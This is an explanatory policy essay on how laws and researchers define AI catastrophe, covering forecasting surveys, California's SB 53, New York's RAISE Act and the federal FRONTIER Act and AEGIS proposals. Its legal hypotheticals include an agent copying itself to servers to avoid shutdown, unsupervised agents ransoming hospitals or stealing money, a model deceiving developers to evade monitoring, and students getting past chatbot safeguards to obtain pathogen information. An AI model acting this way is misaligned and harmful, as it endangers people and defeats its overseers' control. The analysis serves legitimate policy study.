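
They also wrote that planning for response and recovery was "not applicable" to AI, because nobody knows which path a catastrophe would take. This seems wrong on their own account. If AI mainly amplifies pandemics and nuclear war, faster vaccine development and food stockpiles would also help after an AI catastrophe.

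### Why an existential catastrophe differs in kind

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of this definition comes from an earlier paper by Bostrom, which Willis and colleagues discuss. He sorted disasters by how many people they affect and how badly. For example, the thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone but can be endured, while a genocide is terminal for one people but not for humanity. An existential disaster is global and terminal, because it would destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

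Under this definition, humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe and still be alive. The philosopher Toby Ord's examples include an environment so damaged that survivors can never rebuild civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that controls the whole world for good. The Act would not count either as existential, because Congress limited the term to extinction. (Some of these losses could also come about gradually, without any single event.)

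A disaster that killed 90 percent of humanity would leave about 820 million people, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century, and their descendants might eventually rebuild. If it killed everyone, the death toll would be only a ninth higher, but there would be no descendants. Anyone who cares about future generations will think this difference is enormous. Someone who counts only people alive today may regard extinction as a somewhat larger version of the same disaster, so whether extinction differs in kind from other catastrophes depends partly on ethics.

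The practical reasons for treating extinction separately from other catastrophes depend less on ethics. Governments can apply what they learned from Covid-19 to the next pandemic, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Humanity's survival so far is also no reassurance, because any civilisation able to examine its record will find that it has not yet died out.

But irreversibility is hard to observe. If governments collapsed across the world next year, nobody could tell whether the survivors would recover in two centuries or never. Willis and colleagues have high confidence only that people recover from non-catastrophic events and that extinction is permanent. They have medium confidence in what researchers know about recovery from catastrophes, for which there is some historical evidence, and low confidence about recovery from the collapse of civilisation. Researchers even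 define extinction differently, with some requiring a population of zero and others setting the limit at 5,000 people. There is also disagreement over whether humanity would survive if people uploaded their minds to computers.

For these reasons, existential catastrophe is a useful concept for deciding what to prevent but would make a very poor legal trigger, since courts would no longer exist by the time it was certain that the condition had been met.

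### How a smaller event could become a global one

A global catastrophe can begin with a smaller event. Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts about which of the 302 hazards in a United Nations catalogue could escalate, and used 254 responses. They identified the ten hazards on which respondents agreed most, including deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons, infrastructure disruption and war between states. All 26 people who answered the question about war thought it could escalate, while respondents were split almost evenly on flash floods.

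AI was not in the catalogue, but respondents added it, along with climate change. Stauffer and colleagues describe both as processes that can create or amplify other hazards.

A very large volcanic eruption shows how a regional disaster can escalate into a global one, with most of the harm happening far from the volcano. The lava and ash do regional damage, but the gases rise into the atmosphere, combine with water and form tiny particles that reflect sunlight. Temperatures and rainfall then drop around the world, harvests fail, and between 1 billion and 2.9 billion people could lose their food supply.

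An AI catastrophe could spread through institutions in a similar way. Suppose a fault in a widely used AI system stops bank payments in several countries for two weeks. Importers cannot pay for grain, governments that fear shortages ban exports, and prices rise even in countries that never used the system. Riots bring down two governments, and a neighbour takes the chance to invade. The resulting war might kill millions of people, even though the original fault killed nobody.

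The survey only modestly supports this kind of story. Respondents judged whether a hazard *could* escalate, not how often it does, and most wars between states have not led to a global catastrophe. Algal blooms also made the top ten, which suggests that respondents applied a fairly low standard for "could". But the argument holds even if only one failure in a great many spreads, and the shared characteristics Stauffer and colleagues identify, such as self-propagation and the ability to bypass established responses, are plausible reasons why a few would.

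Escalation also gives people opportunities to intervene. Stauffer and colleagues call actions that slow or stop the spread "circuit-breakers". In the payments example, an agreement not to ban grain exports might be one, and it would work even if nobody had found the software fault.

Each extra step, however, makes a definition harder to apply. Anyone using it has to decide whether the war and the payments failure are one event, and how long to keep counting deaths. If the test is whether AI materially contributed, the payments failure is clearly an AI event, but the war may not be.

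### What a forecast of AI catastrophe measures

Researchers cannot calculate the frequency of AI catastrophes from past cases, so they have asked people for estimates. The most careful early attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-term questions, and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. They wrote forecasts, argued about them for months and revised them.

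Karger and colleagues defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table sets their results beside two surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, who used different wording:

| Forecasters | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
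| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10 percent of humanity | By 2100 | 2.1 percent |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 12 percent |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38 percent |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 3 percent |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2022 | The effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Long run | 5 percent |
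| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5 percent |

The tournament used the same wording for both groups, so their answers are comparable. The experts thought an AI catastrophe almost six times as likely as the superforecasters did. Dividing each group's figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe gives 18 percent for the superforecasters and 25 percent for the experts. This is rough, because the ratio of two medians is not the median of the ratios. The groups therefore disagreed mainly about how likely an AI catastrophe was, and much less about how likely one was to lead to extinction.

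The 5 percent figures refer to different outcomes and periods. Willis and colleagues cite an estimate by 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, that AI had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050. Another figure is for an "extremely bad" outcome at any time, and the 2023 figure includes a future in which everyone is alive but permanently powerless. A headline could report all of them as "experts see a 5 percent chance of AI catastrophe".

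Wording affects survey answers even when the subject hardly changes. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked one group about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, and the median estimate was 5 percent. They asked another group about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second outcome is a case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

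All these forecasts are several years old, so they show better how definitions affect an estimate than how high the risk is now.

There is no fixed rate for converting a forecast from one death threshold to another. The only certainty is that an event that kills at least 820 million people cannot be more probable than one that kills at least 10 million, because any event that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one. To say how much less probable it is, a forecaster needs a view of how quickly the chance falls as the death toll rises. One simple model makes the probability of at least *x* deaths proportional to *x* to the power of −*a*, where a larger *a* means that very large events are rarer. If the chance of at least 10 million deaths is 5 percent, the chance of at least 820 million is about 0.55 percent when *a* is 0.5 and about 0.06 percent when *a* is 1, and nobody has the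 data to choose between these values for AI.

Dates cause a similar but milder problem. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 5 percent between 2022 and 2050 adds up to about 13 percent by 2100, so someone who says 5 percent and someone who says 13 percent may agree completely.

Forecasters also have to decide which disasters to attribute to AI. If a false warning from an AI system started a nuclear war, one forecaster might count it as an AI catastrophe and another as a nuclear one. The second would give a lower probability of AI catastrophe even if both expected the same future. Anyone who added up separate forecasts for AI and nuclear war could count that war twice or leave it out.

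## More than 50 people or $1 billion: California's SB 53

A forecaster can explain in a note why a nuclear war does or doesn't count as an AI catastrophe, but legislators have to settle such questions in the law itself, because companies must know what it requires of them. California's legislature defined catastrophe in SB 53, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that became law on 29 September 2025. The law's threshold is a tiny fraction of the ten million deaths used in research on global risk, and drafters of federal bills have since borrowed its wording.

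SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" under the law has to meet five conditions:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It is a risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a harm.
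3. The harm is large enough: more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or property losses and damage exceed $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

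A risk that meets all five can still fall under one of three exclusions.

### Foreseeable and material

The law does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to matter. If a company's tests show that its model can guide a beginner through making nerve gas, the risk of an attack is probably both foreseeable and material. A one-in-a-trillion chance that the model escapes from a test computer and derails a train may be foreseeable, in the sense that someone has imagined it, but it is too small to be material.

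The law therefore sets an exact threshold for the harm but not for its probability. Two careful companies could agree that a model might help kill 51 people and still disagree about whether the chance is high enough to count as a catastrophic risk.

The definition is also limited to frontier models, so it would not apply if a small program built only to design proteins helped someone make a toxin that killed 500 people. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, illustrates the danger of chemical weapons with the medicine-design system that researchers altered in 2022. The law would not have covered that system because it was a specialised tool.

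### A material contribution

If a group has failed for months at one step in making a nerve agent and a frontier model finds the mistake, the model contributes materially to the attack that follows, even though people bought the chemicals and released the gas. A model that only corrected the spelling in the group's manifesto would not contribute materially. The law sets no threshold for cases in between, such as a model that saved the group two weeks.

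Because the condition includes the word "storage", it also covers theft. A company that never releases a model still has a catastrophic risk to assess if thieves could copy the model from a badly protected server and use it to build a weapon.

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, used two other tests in successive versions. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The version that passed in 2024 covered harms that a model "caused or materially enabled". If the group could easily have hired a chemist to find the same mistake, the attack would have been only slightly harder without the model and might not have counted under the early test. Under SB 53 it probably would count, because the model supplied the missing step.

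### People and property

"More than 50" means at least 51, and on the natural reading the dead and the seriously injured count together. An attack that kills 20 people and seriously injures 31 others would therefore meet the threshold. Both of the Assembly committee's analyses summarise the threshold as a number of "deaths", which makes it sound harder to reach than it is. The law doesn't define "serious injury", so a company would have to guess whether, for example, a week in hospital is enough.

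Property can be "tangible or intangible". If an unsupervised AI agent stole $1.2 billion from accounts at a bank, the loss would probably qualify, since lawyers usually treat money in an account as intangible property. If the bank's shares then lost $3 billion in value, that loss would not count, because the law excludes losses in the value of equity.

It is less clear whether lost output counts as lost property. In the example of a port with $200 million of wrecked cranes and $900 million of lost production, the owners of the cranes have clearly lost property, but a factory that made fewer goods than planned may not have. A court might well count only the $200 million. SB 53 is narrower here than the working definition of catastrophe, which includes economic potential.

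### A single incident

The July 2025 draft covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups told the committee that this wording was contradictory and greatly expanded the bill, and the final law refers only to a single incident.

An agent that poisons a city's water supply one night causes a single incident. Six hundred unrelated thefts of $2 million each, by different agents, do not add up to one, although the total is $1.2 billion. If one agent emptied accounts at 400 banks over three months, it would have been a scheme under the draft. Under the final wording it is unclear, and the law has nothing like the insurers' rule that treats a series of computer failures with a common cause as one event. (Harm that builds up without any identifiable event is plainly outside the definition.)

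### What the model has to do

A frontier model that helps someone design a truck bomb might contribute to 200 deaths, but ordinary explosives are not on the list of weapons. For listed weapons, the help must be "expert-level", a term SB 53 also leaves undefined. The Assembly committee explained the term by contrasting a search engine, which can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can combine that information and guide the user through making one.

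For cyberattacks and other crimes, the answer depends mainly on whether people are supervising the model. Suppose a company tells an agent to earn money and leaves it alone for a week. The agent locks the computers of several hospitals for ransom, and 60 patients die. This meets the condition. If a criminal gang directs the same attack step by step, it probably does not, because people are overseeing the model, even though their purpose is criminal.

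Most accidents fall outside the definition too. A fault in a frontier model that led to wrong doses in five hundred hospitals might kill thousands of people, but a doctor who made the same mistake would normally have been negligent, and negligence is not murder or assault. The legislature's findings mention "malfunctions" alongside malicious uses, but a malfunction meets the definition only if the model carries out a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, or evades control. Murder also requires a certain state of mind, and the law doesn't specify how to find the equivalent in software.

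Evading control counts even if the model commits no crime. For example, an incident would qualify if an agent copied itself to rented servers to avoid being shut down, and generated so much traffic there that an emergency telephone line failed and 60 callers died. The agent would not have evaded control if the engineers could have stopped it at any time but were not paying attention.

### The exclusions

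The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model of any size. The exclusion clearly applies if a chatbot repeats the warning on a bottle of bleach about which cleaners produce poisonous gas. It probably does not apply if the chatbot takes fragments from 40 scientific papers, corrects an error in one and writes a working procedure. A company also cannot argue that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer, because that chatbot is a foundation model too.

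The Assembly committee described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that shows why this line is hard to draw. Within an hour, students got around the chatbots' safeguards and identified four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The chatbots also explained how to make them and which DNA suppliers might not screen orders. Someone with enough time and training might have found much of this in published papers. Whether the exclusion covered the chatbots' answers would depend on how much the chatbots had added by selecting and organising the material.

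SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, but only for information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get. SB 53 doesn't mention an ordinary person, so a company could argue that a procedure in a specialist journal is publicly accessible even if few people would know where to look.

SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If the US military lawfully used a frontier model to plan a strike and 70 people died, this would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The exclusion could also exclude the accidental exchange of weapons that concerns Drexel and Withers. It does not cover unlawful federal activity, and it does not mention state police or foreign governments.

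The last exclusion is for harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software "if the frontier model did not materially contribute". For example, if a chemical plant uses a frontier model to write its newsletter and an unrelated control program opens the wrong valve, the model's maker does not have to assess the risk of such an accident. This exclusion seems unnecessary, because the definition already requires a material contribution, but it reassures companies whose models run inside many other products.

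### How the numbers arose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used the term "critical harm" instead of "catastrophic risk". The table compares that bill with the July 2025 draft of SB 53 and the final law.

| | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53, final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
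| Money | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation from 2026 | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, excluding losses of equity value |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | The model conducts or assists in an attack | The model attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Crimes involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
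| Evading control | Not listed separately | Listed | Listed |
| Other grave harms | Included if of comparable severity | Not included | Not included |

Under SB 1047, $500 million in damage was enough for a cyberattack or other crime to qualify, but not for a weapons attack. A biological attack that killed three people and closed a city centre for a year would not have met the weapons clause, though it might have qualified as another grave harm "of comparable severity".

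When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether people were using them in risky settings, according to the parts of his veto message that the committee quotes. He did not object to the bill's threshold of harm. He then set up a working group, which recommended in June 2025 that policymakers concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people already face from older technologies such as search engines. This recommendation helps explain the list of conduct and the exclusion for public information, but not why the threshold is 50 people or $1 billion.

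The legislature seems not to have recorded a reason for either number. In July the Assembly committee defended the threshold of 100 people, saying it would capture only "the most dire situations". The amended bill text in the same document changes 100 to 50. The committee explained other amendments over several pages, such as those on audits and revenue limits, but did not discuss this one.

The committee's next analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and written for a hearing that September, lists many changes "to address opposition concerns", including the narrower definitions and the new exclusions. Halving the required number of victims cannot have been one of these concessions, because it broadens the definition. The analysis uses the new figure without comment, and the findings in the final law do not explain it either.

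Lowering the threshold from 100 victims to 50, with the damage figure still at $1 billion, doubled the property damage implicitly equated with one victim, from $10 million to $20 million. The committee's analyses don't present the threshold as a judgement about the value of a life, but any definition that sets people and money side by side implies one.

Inflation will change this ratio again. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts every year, while the $1 billion in SB 53 is fixed. At 3 percent annual inflation, it would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but its review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

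### What the definition does

The definition mostly determines what companies have to write down and report. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments. It also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries about models it uses internally, normally every three months.

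Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. But all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also bars all of them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A critical safety incident, which a company has to report, can be much smaller than a catastrophe. Losing control of a frontier model counts if one person breaks an arm as a result. So does the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, if it leads to an injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

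The duties in SB 53 are additional to those in other laws, so smaller harms can still be unlawful. If a frontier model's bad advice killed ten people, for example, their families could still sue for negligence. SB 53 fines large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement or ignoring their own framework, but not for causing a catastrophe.

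SB 1047 would have gone further than SB 53 by prohibiting a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for repeat offences. A rough threshold is easier to accept in SB 53, because a company that misjudges it would leave a paragraph out of a report, whereas under SB 1047 it would have released a model unlawfully.

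The law contains a second, slightly different definition for whistleblowers. California Labor Code section 1107 refers to a "foundation model" instead of the main definition's "frontier model", so it has no minimum amount of computing power. For example, a frontier developer might also train a smaller general-purpose model that turns out to be unusually good at designing viruses. The main chapter does not require the company to assess this model. But an employee whose job is to assess such risks could be legally protected when warning the Attorney General about it, if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger to the public.

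### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. The Assembly committee found that the two bills defined risks and critical incidents in similar ways. Their requirements differed more. The New York bill gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. It also protected contractors who reported problems, whereas California had removed contractors from its whistleblower rules by September.

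These details are from the bill as New York's legislature first passed it. The state later amended the bill, and Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the final law would take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Objections to the definition

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, told the committee in July 2025 that the definition was vague and speculative. Its letter quoted the phrase "materially likely", which is not in the definition, and criticised a limit of $100 million in computing costs that came from SB 1047, not SB 53. But it was right that "evading control" has no technical test. If an agent ignores one instruction to stop and obeys the next, the law does not make clear whether it has evaded control.

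This vagueness may not put companies at much legal risk. Each large developer chooses and publishes its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time does not count as false or misleading. The vagueness is more of a problem for the public, because two companies could use the same legal term but set different thresholds for it.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that the July draft covered dangers that already existed without AI, such as ransomware. The legislature addressed much of this objection by counting a model's conduct only when it acted without meaningful human oversight, and by excluding risks from information that was already public. In September the trade groups said the bill still focused on the size of a company rather than the risk of its models, and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as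 a small developer of influential models. Newsom's working group had also warned against using general measures of company size.

This criticism applies to the framework requirement but not to the definition, which has no revenue limit. A start-up that trained a frontier model would still have to report critical safety incidents. The exclusion of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is a bigger gap. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that these models might pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and that California might then need another law.

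A stronger criticism is that the list of conduct is too narrow. It leaves out large accidents, conventional bombs, and cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help. The last omission is especially hard to justify. The Assembly committee argued that a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write the malicious code and find weaknesses by itself. That ability is just as worrying when a person uses the code. A defender of the law could reply that prosecutors can already charge the attacker, and that help with an attack is hard to distinguish from ordinary programming. But prosecutors can also charge someone who makes a chemical weapon, and the law still covers expert-level help with that.

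The number 50 is arbitrary, but this matters less than it seems because companies mainly use the definition before anything has happened, to decide which capabilities to test. A model that could help an amateur release nerve gas in a crowded station could probably contribute to 101 casualties as easily as 51. The exact number becomes important after an event with, say, 70 victims, which a threshold of 100 would exclude. Even then, the separate rule would require companies to report a loss of control that injured anyone.

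Causation could be very hard to prove after an attack. Investigators might find that the poisoners had used a frontier model, two textbooks and advice from a chemist. If the poisoners had run the model on their own computers, there might be no record of its output. They might also have modified the model before using it. The trade groups wanted the law to exempt developers from obligations for models that unaffiliated people have substantially changed, but the final text does not.

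For a risk assessment, however, a company can estimate how much a model would contribute instead of proving what caused a past event. For example, it can compare how two groups of beginners do on the same harmless laboratory task, one with the model and one with only a search engine. Proof is still a problem for incident reports, and the trade groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. The law allows the company to amend its report later, so it can report an attack while still investigating whether its model made a material contribution.

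## The same threshold as a test for stopping a model

A company that misjudges the threshold in SB 53 may have to correct a report. If the same threshold decides whether the government may stop a model, a misjudgement can shut down a useful product or leave a dangerous one running. Two federal proposals from 2026 use the threshold this way: the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, and AEGIS, a draft that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, circulated privately in Congress. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

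### What the FRONTIER Act changes in California's wording

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It had five original co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains that the bill supplies the legislative text for one part of the Great American AI Act, a longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan had already released.

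The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost as California does. It has the same exclusions and the same threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion, and it also counts intangible property but not a fall in share prices. The important differences are in the clause on weapons.

Obernolte's bill adds cyber weapons to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on California's list. The federal bill could therefore cover a ransomware attack on hospitals that a gang directs step by step, because the model helped to make a weapon. SB 53 probably does not cover such an attack. But the federal bill does not define "cyber weapon", and lawyers could argue about whether ordinary ransomware is one.

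The bill also replaces California's "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available". This broadens the clause in one way, because the help no longer has to be sophisticated, but it may also reopen a gap that California had closed. The federal bill keeps California's exclusion for public information, which does not let a company cite a rival's chatbot as the public source. The new phrase in the weapons clause has no such limit. If three companies' chatbots would all correct the same mistake in a recipe for nerve gas, each company could argue that the help was publicly available from the other two.

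### When a catastrophic risk is "imminent"

The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This test is less restrictive than it sounds, because a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. For example, a house with bad wiring is at risk of fire now, even if it doesn't burn for years.

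Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The amateur might need a year to learn the laboratory work. If "imminent" means that people are about to die, the Secretary has to wait, and by then thousands of people will have copies that no order can recall. If it means that the risk itself exists or is about to exist, the Secretary can act before publication.

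The second reading fits the wording better, but it makes "imminent" nearly redundant, because nearly every catastrophic risk that a company finds in a finished model is present in this sense. Judges usually try to give each word in a law some effect, so they might require the harm to be fairly close. The bill also lets the Secretary skip advance notice when the "imminence" of the risk leaves no time for it, which suggests that some imminent risks are more urgent than others.

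### How an emergency order would work

An order could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary could make the restriction narrow, for example by letting hospitals keep using a model while preventing anonymous users from running it as an agent. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

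The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the Secretary served such an order on 1 March, the main deadlines would be:

1. By 11 March, the company may apply for an expedited hearing.
2. If it applies on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, although the official who decides works for the Secretary or is the Secretary.
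3. On 15 April, 45 days after service, the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one.
4. A final order issued that day would last until 14 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only after making a new finding each time.

No court could review the provisional order until a final order was issued, except on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. A company could lose the use of a model for up to 45 days without ordinary judicial review. After that it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. A violation would cost up to $10 million a day, and someone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

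Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. Agencies could still use their other powers for other reasons, such as fraud against consumers. The government's own lawful activities don't count as a source of catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could not use an order to stop the armed forces from lawfully using a model, however dangerous that use was.

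Any frontier developer could receive an order, but only "very large" ones would need a licensed independent evaluator. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. The Secretary would have to learn about dangerous models from smaller companies mainly through incident reports. The bill's reporting rules are stricter than SB 53's, because a company would have to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights within 72 hours even if nobody had been hurt.

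### Anthropic's AEGIS draft

The AEGIS draft is dated 29 September 2026, and Politico reported on it on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The draft calls such a danger an "enumerated risk" because the law would list the qualifying causes.

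That list leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with murder, assault, extortion and theft. If a model gave a terrorist group the missing step for making nerve gas, the Secretary could stop the model under the FRONTIER Act but apparently not under AEGIS. A $1.2 billion theft by an unsupervised agent would qualify under AEGIS only if it involved a cyberattack or the agent had evaded control, though one of these would often be true.

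An independent evaluator who found an imminent enumerated risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that neither the department nor any other federal agency or official could suspend the model directly, even if the department agreed with the evaluator.

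| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Causes | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and listed crimes; evading control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading control |
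| Evaluators | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Registered with the Commerce Department |
| Who stops the model | The Secretary of Commerce, with judicial review later | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Other federal officials | May not act on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk | May not suspend a model |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Overrides state rules on the same subjects |

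AEGIS would probably apply to fewer companies. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), traces the draft to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

### A model expected to cause $600 million in damage

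A threshold for harm already done is easy to understand. After a cyberattack, investigators add up the losses and compare the total with $1 billion. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act appears to work roughly this way. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill as letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents.

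The FRONTIER Act and AEGIS use a threshold for foreseen harm, so the government can act before anyone dies. But officials have to compare $1 billion with a forecast, which is rarely a single number.

An evaluator might judge that a model is likely to attack payment systems without human supervision, causing $600 million in damage but hurting nobody. If the evaluator is certain of the figure, the model falls short of the threshold in both texts, and the government cannot use either power to stop it.

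But the evaluator might have reached $600 million by averaging several possible outcomes:

| Damage | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 70 percent | $210 million |
| $900 million | 20 percent | $180 million |
| $2.1 billion | 10 percent | $210 million |

The expected damage is still $600 million, but there is now a 10 percent chance that the damage will exceed $1 billion. The test in the FRONTIER Act is whether there is a foreseeable and material *risk* of more than $1 billion in damage. A 10 percent chance is surely material, so the model qualifies. Under this test, the chance of a very bad outcome matters more than the expected damage. A model with a 5 percent chance of causing $2 billion in damage and no chance of causing any other damage might therefore qualify too, although its expected damage is only $100 million.

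Neither proposal appears to set the probability at which a risk becomes serious enough to stop a model. One Secretary might stop a model with a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe, while the next might wait for 30 percent. The choice between $600 million and $1 billion is fairly minor by comparison.

Suppose the evaluator reports the uncertain forecast. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours if the model also failed the bill's test of acceptable risk. If there was no time for notice, the Secretary could restrict the model immediately, and the company would get its hearing afterwards.

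Under AEGIS, the evaluator would also report within 72 hours, but the department would then have to prepare a court case, and the model could stay in use until a judge acted. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours, but the judge would have to understand a technical forecast well enough to rule on it. If the forecast gave a 10 percent chance of qualifying harm, the company's lawyers would no doubt emphasise the 90 percent chance that no such harm would occur.

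The FRONTIER Act's bar on other agencies covers only action on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the evaluator was certain that a model would do $600 million in damage, another agency could still act against it for a reason given by some other law. News reports describe the bar in AEGIS without that limit. If that bar applies whatever the reason for the suspension, no federal agency could suspend the model.

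### Weighing benefits against risk

Under the FRONTIER Act's second test, evaluators would assess whether a very large developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" for a model, meaning enough protection for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The comparison takes account of the probability and size of both the benefits and the harm.

The hypothetical payments model could easily pass this test. If it would bring $5 billion in benefits, these would outweigh the $600 million in expected damage. On a strict reading, outcomes below $1 billion are not catastrophic risks and don't count, so only the 10 percent chance of $2.1 billion in damage remains, which is $210 million in expected damage.

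Oddly, the Secretary could therefore stop the payments model even though an evaluator has no duty to refer it. An evaluator must refer a model to the Secretary only if the model fails to reach an acceptable level *and* does so in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. (The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only the second condition.) With $5 billion in benefits, the payments model doesn't meet the first condition. But the Secretary's power to issue an order doesn't depend on benefits, so the Secretary could still act after learning about the risk from someone else.

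Some comparison of this kind is hard to avoid. If no risk were acceptable, companies could not release powerful models, and people would lose any medical or scientific advances those models might have brought. A fixed limit on risk would also apply equally to a model that designs vaccines and one that writes advertisements.

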